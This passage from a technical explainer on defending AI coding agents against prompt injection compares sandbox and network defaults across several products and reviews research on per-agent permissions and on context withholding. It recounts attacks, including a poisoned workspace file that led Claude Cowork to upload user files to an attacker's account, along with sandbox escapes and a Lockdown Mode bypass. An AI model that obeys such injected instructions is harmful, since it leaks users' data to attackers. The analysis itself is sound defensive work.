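Claude Code's default settings provide less protection than this. According to Anthropic's *Configure the sandboxed Bash tool*, the sandbox is off until the user enables it. Even then, commands can read most of the computer, including common credential files, so only the network limit would prevent the theft. The list of permitted domains starts empty, but the user's permission settings determine what happens when a command tries an address that isn't on it. If Claude Code asks for approval, the employee who has just pasted the prompt may well agree.

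The sandbox covers only shell commands. The agent's built-in tools for reading files and fetching web pages follow separate permission rules, and local MCP servers run with the user's full access. A developer who blocks a folder in the sandbox therefore also has to block it for the file-reading tool.

### Default network limits at OpenAI and GitHub

OpenAI's *Agent internet access*, which predates the new Codex Cloud released in October 2026, describes a cloud agent that works offline by default. Setup scripts have full internet access to install the project's dependencies, but this access is turned off when the agent starts work. A developer can allow the agent to reach chosen domains, or start from a preset list of about 70 that software projects commonly use. The developer can also restrict the agent to request types meant for fetching data.

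On a developer's own computer, Codex can write only to the current workspace by default, and the commands it runs have no network access. It asks for approval before exceeding these limits. OpenAI (2026) uses a less restrictive network policy for its own staff, which allows expected destinations, blocks some others and requires approval for unfamiliar ones.

GitHub's default is more permissive. Copilot's coding agent, now called the cloud agent, has a firewall that allows connections to GitHub and to a recommended list of software sources. When the firewall blocks a request, it adds a warning to the proposed code change, giving the blocked address and the command that tried to reach it, so a reviewer may discover a failed attack. But the firewall covers only programs that the agent starts through its command-line tool. It doesn't apply to MCP servers or setup steps, and GitHub warns that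 a sophisticated attack may get around it.

ChatGPT's Lockdown Mode is an optional setting for people who handle sensitive data. According to OpenAI's *Lockdown Mode*, the setting restricts browsing to cached pages and disables agent mode, deep research (which compiles reports from many sources) and file downloads for data analysis. On personal accounts it also blocks connected apps from some live services and actions, but in company-managed workspaces the administrator has to decide which apps are safe.

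| Product | Default network access for the agent | Important gap |
|---|---|---|
| Codex in the cloud, before October 2026 | None after setup | Setup scripts have full access |
| Codex on a local computer | None for commands, cached web search | The user can approve exceptions |
| Copilot's cloud agent | GitHub and a recommended allowlist | MCP servers and setup steps |
| ChatGPT in Lockdown Mode (off by default) | Cached browsing, with limits on apps | Codex, and apps that an administrator allows |

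Lockdown Mode is designed mainly to stop data from leaving. OpenAI says a cached page or uploaded file can still contain an injection and cause a wrong answer. The mode also doesn't guarantee that data can't leave. In November 2026, TechRadar's *AI security controls are only as strong as the wider application environment* reported that researchers had bypassed the mode and obtained a user's chat history, and that OpenAI had patched the flaw.

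### What an allowed address permits

An allowlist that checks only the destination can let through an attack that uses a trusted address. An outside researcher reported such a case in Claude Cowork. The user's workspace contained a file controlled by the attacker, with hidden instructions and a key to the attacker's Anthropic account. Claude followed the instructions and uploaded other files from the workspace to that account. The proxy allowed the upload because it went to Anthropic's servers, which Cowork needs to access in order to work.

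Anthropic concluded that allowing an address gives the agent access to every function at that address. In this case, permission to contact the model also let the agent upload files to anyone's account. The company's new proxy accepts only requests that carry the virtual machine's own session token, so it rejects an attacker's key. The proxy has to run inside the virtual machine because requests from Cowork look like any other customer's by the time they reach Anthropic's servers.

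The same problem applies to large public sites. OpenAI's ready-made list includes github.com and google.com, which both offer far more than software downloads. An attacker can publish a page on GitHub, so an injection can still enter the context from an allowed site. Blocking request types meant for uploads makes it harder to send data out, but the agent can still send some data in the web address it requests. GitHub's firewall also accepts rules for a single path on a site, which is safer if the agent needs only one project's files.

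The new Codex Cloud can join a private network run with Tailscale, a service that connects a company's computers and internal tools. Tailscale warns that Codex could reach nearly everything on the network by default. A successful injection could then let an attacker use internal services that they can't reach from outside. Tailscale advises customers to label the agent's machines and write separate access rules for them, so that the agent doesn't inherit the access of the employee who connected it.

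Custom software can also be a weakness. Anthropic reports that the standard isolation components in its products held, while its own allowlist proxy failed. Developers who have a choice should probably prefer widely used components to new ones, and carefully check the parts that connect them.

### What isolation hides and what leaves the sandbox

Companies often run security software on employees' computers to watch for suspicious programs and connections. This software can't inspect activity inside Cowork's virtual machine, which appears to it as a single process. Administrators can retrieve event logs afterwards, but Anthropic acknowledges that this isn't the same as live monitoring.

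Logs from the agent can also supply information that ordinary security software lacks. After an alert about unusual activity by Codex, OpenAI's security staff can compare the activity with the user's request, the tool results and any blocked connections. Codex doesn't export these logs by default, so a company has to set this up in advance. Logs are less useful when an injection uses a permitted function because, as Anthropic points out, the record may show only a successful, authorised request.

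The other problem is that the agent's work usually has to leave the sandbox. If an injection makes a coding agent add a backdoor to a program, the sandbox contains the backdoor only until the developer runs the program elsewhere. Some files may run without the developer choosing to run them. Git, for example, can automatically run scripts stored in a project's .git folder. Codex makes this folder and the folders for its own settings read-only. It can't do the same for ordinary source files, because it has to edit them, so someone still has to review the changes before running the code with wider access.

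Sandboxes can also have flaws. *Codex Sandbox Escapes Show Why Agent Guardrails Can't Live Inside the Agent* (Smith, 2026) reports two in Codex that OpenAI has since patched.

### Separate permissions for each sub-agent

Even when a sandbox works correctly, an injection can make an agent misuse the access its task requires. Suppose a developer asks for repairs to a login system. A coordinating agent assigns testing to one sub-agent, the runner, and editing to another, the patcher. The test output contains an attacker's instruction to replace the secret key that the system uses to sign login tokens. The key is in an ordinary source file within the workspace, so a sandbox shared by both sub-agents would let the runner change it.

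Bouras, Dai and Mechtaev (2026), in *Authority Is Not a String*, address this with CapScope, which gives each agent its own permissions:

1. Before any agent reads the project's files, a model receives the user's request and a list of file names. It predicts which files and commands the task will need. Ordinary software checks the prediction and fixes it as the upper limit for the task.
2. When the coordinator delegates work, it requests permissions for the sub-agent. The software grants only those within the limit.
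3. Before each tool call, the software checks the permissions of the agent making it, and blocks the call if none of them covers it.

In the example, the runner can read files and run tests but can't write, so CapScope blocks the change to the key. The patcher can write to source files but hasn't read the test output.

Bouras and colleagues define a permission as a pair (e, φ). Here e is a type of action (reading, writing or running a command), and φ is a test that accepts or rejects the inputs to a tool call. A requested permission (e, φ′) lies within an existing one (e, φ) if

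φ′(a) ⇒ φ(a) for every input a

An existing permission covers a new one only if it already allows everything the new one would. Permission to edit a whole folder covers editing one file in it, but not the reverse. The software checks each part of a compound command separately, so permission to run the tests doesn't cover another command joined to the test command.

The researchers tested CapScope on five small Python projects, each with one bug. They placed an injection in one of five locations: the README, an instruction file for agents, a skill, a source comment or the test output. Each injection was an instruction to do something that would be normal in another task, such as running one of the project's own utilities. The researchers compared four sets of permissions and ran every combination of project, location and permissions three times, for 300 runs in total. All the agents used qwen3.5-flash.

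| Permissions | Runs in which the attack succeeded | Repairs completed | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| No restrictions | 47 of 75 | 72 of 75 | 145 seconds |
| Fixed list of forbidden actions | 46 of 75 | 70 of 75 | 140 seconds |
| One policy for the task, shared by all agents | 33 of 75 | 68 of 75 | 194 seconds |
| CapScope | 3 of 75 | 68 of 75 | 316 seconds |

The list of forbidden actions made almost no difference because the attacks used ordinary actions. The shared policy removed access that the task didn't need, but it still gave every agent all the access that any of them needed. With CapScope, agents attempted the attacker's action in 34 of the 75 runs, so most of the protection came from blocking calls rather than from the model ignoring the injection.

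All three successful attacks against CapScope came through the instruction file, which the coordinator normally reads. Bouras and colleagues explain that injected text can influence how the coordinator describes a subtask and which permissions it requests. Some permissions were also broader than the subtask needed, such as access to a whole folder instead of one file.

CapScope completed four fewer repairs than the unrestricted agents and as many as the agents with a shared policy. In two of its seven failures, the initial prediction left out permission to edit the necessary source file. In two more, the runner found the right repair but couldn't apply it, and no agent passed it to the patcher. The other three runs ended with working software but exceeded the time limit.

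The average time more than doubled, partly because agents often repeated blocked calls. A person watching could have ended those attempts or approved a legitimate action, but the experiment allowed no human approval.

The test covered only five small repairs and one model, so it doesn't show how CapScope would perform on a large project, where the necessary permissions are harder to predict from file names. The injections were also the same under all four sets of permissions, so the results don't measure resistance to an adaptive attack. An attacker who knew the design would probably target the coordinator.

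CapScope isn't designed to keep data secret. Some search commands can read files outside an agent's permitted folders, and a permitted test command runs the project's code, which CapScope doesn't monitor. Bouras and colleagues therefore recommend running the whole system in a sandbox to limit what that code can reach.

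## What the agent loses when context is withheld

CapScope's failed repairs show that any limit on what an agent reads or does can deprive it of something the task needs. Agents do about as well without some material, but they can only guess when other material is missing.

### Four kinds of loss

The agent may lack a fact it needs. *Effective and Efficient Context Retrieval via Partial Dependency Graph* (2026) gives an example from PyFilesystem, a Python library for handling files. A model has to write the function iteratepath, which relies on normpath, another function in the project. A search tool that returns only the five most similar pieces of code can miss normpath, because a function doesn't have to resemble the code that uses it. The model may then write its own version of normpath, which could behave slightly differently. A human developer would start from a likely function and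 follow its calls until they found normpath.

The agent may also be unable to change its plan in response to a result. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe an assistant that answers business questions from a database, such as which of two products has the better sales outlook. Normally the model reads the results of its query and tries another if they don't answer the question. In the safer version, it writes the query and the analysis code in advance and never reads the data. If the records for one product stop in March, the program compares three months with a full year, and the model has no chance to correct it. Most of the failures in Peters-Gill and colleagues' tests of CaMeL were of this kind.

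A fixed format loses details that don't fit its fields. Suppose a customer reports that invoices show the wrong total, but only if someone added the discount after confirming the order. A helper that returns a bug type, a file and line numbers can pass on "wrong output" and a location, but not the condition, which is the most useful part of the report.

Finally, people may have to supply or approve what the agent used to find itself. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues' shopping assistant summarises reviews of products such as toasters. In the safe version, the user has to come up with a fixed set of categories, such as price and ease of use, and separate models score each review against them. Someone who knows little about toasters may leave out one that matters. A model can suggest categories before it reads any reviews, but its suggestions probably won't cover a fault peculiar to one toaster.

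An agent can ask people for what it lacks, but it may not ask enough. *FDE-Bench* (2026) tests agents on incomplete business requests. Agents that weren't required to ask questions still asked at least one in 80% to 100% of runs. When they were required to clarify the request, they asked 1.4 to 3.0 times as many questions, depending on the system. How much they recovered depended on how many of the missing requirements they asked about. This comparison covered only five cases, but it suggests that a person who only answers the agent's questions can't easily make up for a withheld document.

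### Guidance files that made little difference

More than 60,000 public repositories contain a guidance file for coding agents, often named AGENTS.md, which typically describes the project's layout, tools and conventions. In *Evaluating AGENTS.md*, Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026) measured how much these files help. They collected 138 programming tasks from 12 lesser-known Python projects whose developers had added such a file. Four agents attempted each task with no guidance file, with a model-generated one, and with the developers' own.

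| Agent's model | Tasks solved, no guidance | Tasks solved, model-written file | Tasks solved, developers' file |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 73.2% | 65.2% | 70.3% |
| GPT-5.2 | 65.2% | 68.1% | 68.1% |
| GPT-5.1 mini | 54.3% | 50.7% | 55.8% |
| Qwen3-30B-Coder | 45.7% | 47.1% | 53.6% |

On average, the developers' files raised the success rate by 2.4 percentage points and the model-written files lowered it by about 2, but neither difference was statistically significant. On another 300 tasks from better-known projects, model-written files lowered the rate by 0.5 points. Model-written files also raised the cost of running the agents by 20% on one set of tasks and 23% on the other, while the developers' files raised it by up to 19%.

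The study could have missed a modest benefit. The p-value for the developers' files was 0.21, which implies a standard error of roughly 1.9 points. The true effect could therefore range from a loss of about 1 point to a gain of about 6, and a study of this size would miss a real gain of 4 points nearly half the time.

Gloaguen and colleagues think the model-written files mostly repeat what the agent can find elsewhere. Agents given an overview of the project reached the relevant files no sooner than agents without one. When the researchers deleted all other documentation, model-written files raised success by an average of 2.7 points on the three agents they tested. A designer who removes both the guidance file and the documentation may therefore lose more than these results suggest.

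*Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?* (Khatri, 2026) reached a similar result with newer models. Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4.6 attempted 15 tasks, and Codex with GPT-5.5 attempted the same 15 and two more. Each agent tried each of its tasks three times in each of three conditions, for 288 usable runs.

| Guidance | Successful runs, Claude Code | Successful runs, Codex |
|---|---|---|
| None | 24 of 45 | 30 of 51 |
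| Whole file always in the context | 25 of 45 | 29 of 51 |
| Files the agent could open when needed | 25 of 45 | 27 of 51 |

This study could have missed a much larger effect. In Khatri's simulations, it would detect a true difference of 30 points only 57% of the time. Detecting 10 points with 80% reliability would take about 120 to 200 tasks. Khatri also resampled the results and put every difference below 10 points for Claude Code and 15 for Codex, but warns that the study had too few tasks to establish those limits firmly.

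The failed attempts are better evidence. Khatri examined those that failed only a few tests and found no missing fact that a guidance file could have supplied. In one attempt, the agent had to refresh a login token before it expired, but wrote code that waited for a failure and then retried. The agent had chosen the wrong design, and knowing the project's conventions wouldn't have corrected that.

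One specific warning did seem to help. The guidance for a project called opshin includes a note that the full set of tests takes more than 20 minutes. Claude Code ran the full set 3.67 times per attempt without the guidance in its context and 2.44 times with it, and the average attempt was about ten minutes shorter with the guidance. This result is only suggestive, because it comes from five tasks and an analysis that Khatri hadn't planned in advance.

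Agents follow these files even when the files don't help. Gloaguen and colleagues found that agents used uv, a Python tool, 1.6 times per task when the guidance mentioned it and fewer than 0.01 times otherwise. An agent that adopts a tool because a file recommends it may also adopt an attacker's recommendation, as the rule-file attacks on Cursor and Copilot showed. A stranger's guidance file is a good candidate for removal because it offers little benefit and agents tend to obey it. The developer's own file is less of a concern if outsiders can't change it.

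### Details the agent can't work out

An interface definition gives a function's name, the inputs it expects and what it returns. These details are somebody's choice, so an agent can't deduce whether another program will use the name send_invoice or invoice_send, or which input it will pass first. The agent can, by contrast, discover the general layout of a project by listing the folders. Removing the definition from the agent's instructions does little harm if the agent can open a file that contains it, but otherwise the agent has to guess.

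*SWE-Bench Pro* (2025), a benchmark of long programming tasks, shows how much such details can matter. GPT-5 completed 25.9% of the tasks and Claude Opus 4.1 22.7% when given a description of the problem, a list of requirements and the interface definitions. With the description alone, they completed 8.4% and 8.2%. Part of the drop is artificial, because the tests require particular names and other reasonable designs fail them. But those designs would also fail in practice if existing software already called a function by a particular name.

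*FeatureBench* (2026) removed only interface definitions and found a smaller effect. Without function signatures and locations, Gemini 3 Pro's completion rate fell from 10.0% to 3.3% and GPT-5.1-Codex's from 20.0% to 16.7%. The experiment had 30 tasks, so these losses amount to two tasks and one task. Showing the agents the tests their code had to pass raised completion far more, to 60.0% and 63.3%. Tests specify the required behaviour in detail, so an agent can check its guesses against them.

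Specific instructions also change what agents do. *Agent Skill Evolution* (2026) compared old and revised versions of skills and found that four agents took a newly required action more often with the revised version, by an average of 23 percentage points (95% confidence interval 15 to 31). Each repository already contained the necessary term, but the agents could not tell from its presence alone that they had to use it.

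### Documentation and code from other files

Documentation should matter most for libraries absent from a model's training data. *To See is Not to Master* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested four older models on two libraries introduced in 2024, both without documentation and with an exact description of every function the task required. The descriptions raised first-attempt success by 5 to 21 percentage points. For DeepSeek-V3, the largest model, it rose from 29.95% to 39.04% on one library and from 27.22% to 37.87% on the other.

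Even with perfect documentation, most attempts by DeepSeek-V3 failed. The models often left out a necessary function or called it incorrectly. The description of one multiplication function included a sentence requiring at least one input to be the library's own kind of array, but a model passed it an ordinary array anyway. A designer who keeps only the function's name and inputs would remove that sentence, which a stronger model might well have used.

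Training models on examples generated from the library's documentation produced larger gains, of 14 to 32 points. A company could do this for a private library so that its agent needs less documentation while it works. But anyone who can alter the documentation before training could influence the model itself, so the company would have to check the documentation first.

Examples may be a particularly useful part of documentation. *When LLMs Meet API Documentation* (2025), a study of less common libraries, recommends that developers provide varied code examples, because models can make mistakes when the examples cover too little. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues' strict format for libraries does not allow examples, so it suits a library with self-explanatory functions better than one whose functions must be combined in a particular order.

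Studies agree less about the value of code from other files in a project. Gu, Jiang and Li (2025), in *What to Retrieve for Effective Retrieval-Augmented Code Generation?*, found that the surrounding code and information about available functions helped models considerably, while similar-looking code often added noise and lowered results by up to 15%. But in *RepoScope* (2025), removing similar functions lowered DeepSeek-V3's score by 11.38%, more than removing any other kind of context. The two studies used different benchmarks and selection methods, which may explain the conflict.

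The studies agree more closely on the value of code directly connected to the task. In the *RepoScope* experiments, the functions that call the new function, and the chains of calls around it, provided the most benefit for their length, while similar code fragments provided the least. A designer shortening the context could therefore cut the fragments that merely look similar first, and keep the code that the new function has to work with. Software can trace those connections without asking a model to judge relevance, although an attacker who can edit the project can still add a connection.

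### What a bug report is worth

Anyone can file a bug report on most public repositories, so a cautious designer might want to keep reports away from a coding agent. *SWE-sweep* (Lieret, Ma et al., 2026) provides an unusually direct measure of what the agent would lose. The study gave agents 20 repositories containing 684 known bugs and varied what the agents knew about the bugs. In most conditions, the agent had to repair all of a repository's bugs in one run.

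| What the agent received | Bugs fixed, GPT-5.6 Sol | Bugs fixed, GPT-5.6 Luna |
|---|---|---|
| No information about the bugs | 4.8% | 2.0% |
| Names of the files to change | 11.0% | 4.8% |
| Exact lines to change | 19.2% | 10.7% |
| Users' bug reports | 75.3% | 36.8% |
| Exact lines, one bug per run | 39.2% | 31.3% |
| Reports and exact lines, one bug per run | 87.3% | 82.9% |

The first row exaggerates the cost of withholding reports, because a developer would normally tell the agent something about the problem. The last two rows better show what a fixed format loses. In both, the agent gets the right location and one bug at a time, but Sol fixed less than half as many bugs without the report's explanation as with it.

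Jacob and colleagues' bug-fixing agent would probably lose less than this, because its helper also returns the type of bug and its judge reads the report. But that helper has to find the right lines itself, while Lieret and colleagues took them from the real repairs. For an agent that fixes reported bugs, it may be better to let the agent read the report and limit what it can do afterwards.

### Web search

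*BeyondSWE* (Chen, Meng and colleagues, 2026) compared coding agents with and without web search on 500 tasks. Of these, 200 were repairs that depended on information from other repositories, 72 were repairs that needed specialist scientific or engineering knowledge, 178 were upgrades to a new version of a library, and 50 involved building a whole project from a written specification. The researchers blocked pages that might reveal the solution. The table shows how many percentage points each model's score changed when it could search.

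| Model | Other repositories | Specialist knowledge | Library upgrades | New projects | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | +4.5 | +4.2 | +2.8 | −1.0 | +2.6 |
| GLM-5 | −0.8 | +2.6 | +5.0 | +3.3 | +2.5 |
| GPT-5.4 | +2.0 | +4.2 | +1.3 | +2.1 | +2.4 |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | −1.0 | +6.9 | −0.6 | +4.1 | +2.4 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | −0.4 | +7.5 | +2.3 | −1.3 | +2.0 |
| Seed-Coder-2.0 | +3.7 | +6.1 | +2.7 | −5.9 | +1.6 |
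| Kimi-K2.5 | +2.5 | 0.0 | −2.3 | +0.9 | +0.3 |
| Qwen3.5-Plus | 0.0 | −4.2 | −1.1 | +2.5 | −0.7 |

Seven of the eight models improved overall, by up to 2.6 points. Scores rose most on specialist repairs, by an average of 3.4 points, and least on new projects, by 0.6. Many of the individual differences are too small to interpret. For example, a change of 4.2 points on the 72 specialist repairs is only three tasks.

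Search lowered the score in 10 of the 32 comparisons. In one case, an agent looked up advice for a newer version of the web framework Django than the project supported, then used a method that didn't work in the project's version. In another, an ambiguous search term led to pages about unrelated subjects. Nobody had planted these pages, so withholding search can prevent some ordinary mistakes as well as attacks.

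These averages may understate how much search helps an agent that uses it well. Codex, running GPT-5.4 at a high reasoning setting, scored 48.48 with its normal instructions and 56.65 with instructions that encouraged it to search. With the second set, it searched about 2.8 times as often, and its score on specialist repairs rose by 19.4 points. The comparison changed the instructions, not web access, so it doesn't directly measure the loss from blocking search. But a designer who tests an agent that rarely searches could conclude too quickly that search has little value.

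### Weighing the benefit against the risk

A designer can decide whether to admit a source by comparing its expected benefit, B, with the expected loss from an attack:

B > p × s × L

Here p is the chance that the source is poisoned, s is the chance that the attack works if the source is poisoned, and L is the loss if the attack works. B and L have to be in the same unit, such as pounds. If the inequality holds, the agent should read the source.

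Suppose a web page has an expected benefit of 3, p is 0.001 and s is 0.05. If a successful attack would cause a loss of 100,000, the expected loss is 5, so the designer should withhold the page. A sandbox that limits the loss to 1,000 reduces the expected loss to 0.05, so the agent can read the page. These numbers and those in the table below are invented.

The designer can also compare ways of giving the agent information from the same page. In this example, a helper that returns only fixed fields keeps two thirds of the benefit and makes an attack a tenth as likely to work.

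| Option (invented numbers) | Benefit | Expected loss | Benefit minus loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Withhold the page | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Admit it in full | 3 | 5 | −2 |
| Admit fixed fields only | 2 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| Admit it in full, inside a sandbox | 3 | 0.05 | 2.95 |

The sandbox looks best here, but it may also prevent useful actions. If it reduced the benefit from 3 to 1, the fixed fields would be better.

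B should count only what the source adds to everything else the agent can read, minus the burden of processing it. If a guidance file repeats the documentation, B may be zero or negative, and the designer can then remove the file without estimating risk. The same is true of old tool results whose removal makes an agent more accurate. If a bug report contains the only description of the problem, B may be nearly the whole value of the task, and the designer then gains more by reducing s or L than by withholding the report.

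The rule treats a small chance of a huge loss as equivalent to a small certain cost. That may be reasonable for a large company with many similar agents, but a loss of 100,000 could close a small business. Many agents may read the same poisoned page on the same day, so even a large company can't assume its losses will be spread evenly.

### Why p is hard to know

The share of pages containing injections could be far higher among those an agent opens than across the web, because attackers can tailor a page to the agent's likely searches, as with the résumé written to match a job advertisement. A security company's scan of a million web pages therefore wouldn't give p for a particular agent.

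The value of the target also affects p. An agent that pays invoices is more attractive to attackers than one that drafts meeting notes, so a designer can't safely use the note-drafting agent's estimate of p for the invoice agent. If a company raises its agent's payment limit tenfold and L rises in proportion, p may rise too as more attackers take an interest. The expected loss would then grow more than tenfold.

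Past experience is also a weak guide. A documentation site may have a clean record because few agents relied on it. Once many companies add it to their lists of approved sources, attackers have more reason to break into it. Some successful injections go unnoticed, so a company's records can make p look lower than it is.

The designer doesn't need an exact estimate of p, and can instead calculate the value at which the decision changes, B / (s × L). In the invented example, this is 0.0006 without the sandbox, or about one poisoned page in 1,700. It would be hard to rule out a rate that high for pages from an open web search. With the sandbox, the threshold rises to 0.06, which leaves much more room for error in estimating p.

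Against an attacker who has chosen this particular agent, even 6% may be too low. The cautious approach is to set p to 1 and calculate the largest loss the benefit would justify, B / s. Here that is 60, so the sandbox would have to limit the damage to 60 instead of 1,000. The result still depends on s, which can also rise sharply when an attacker has time to practise on the same kind of agent.
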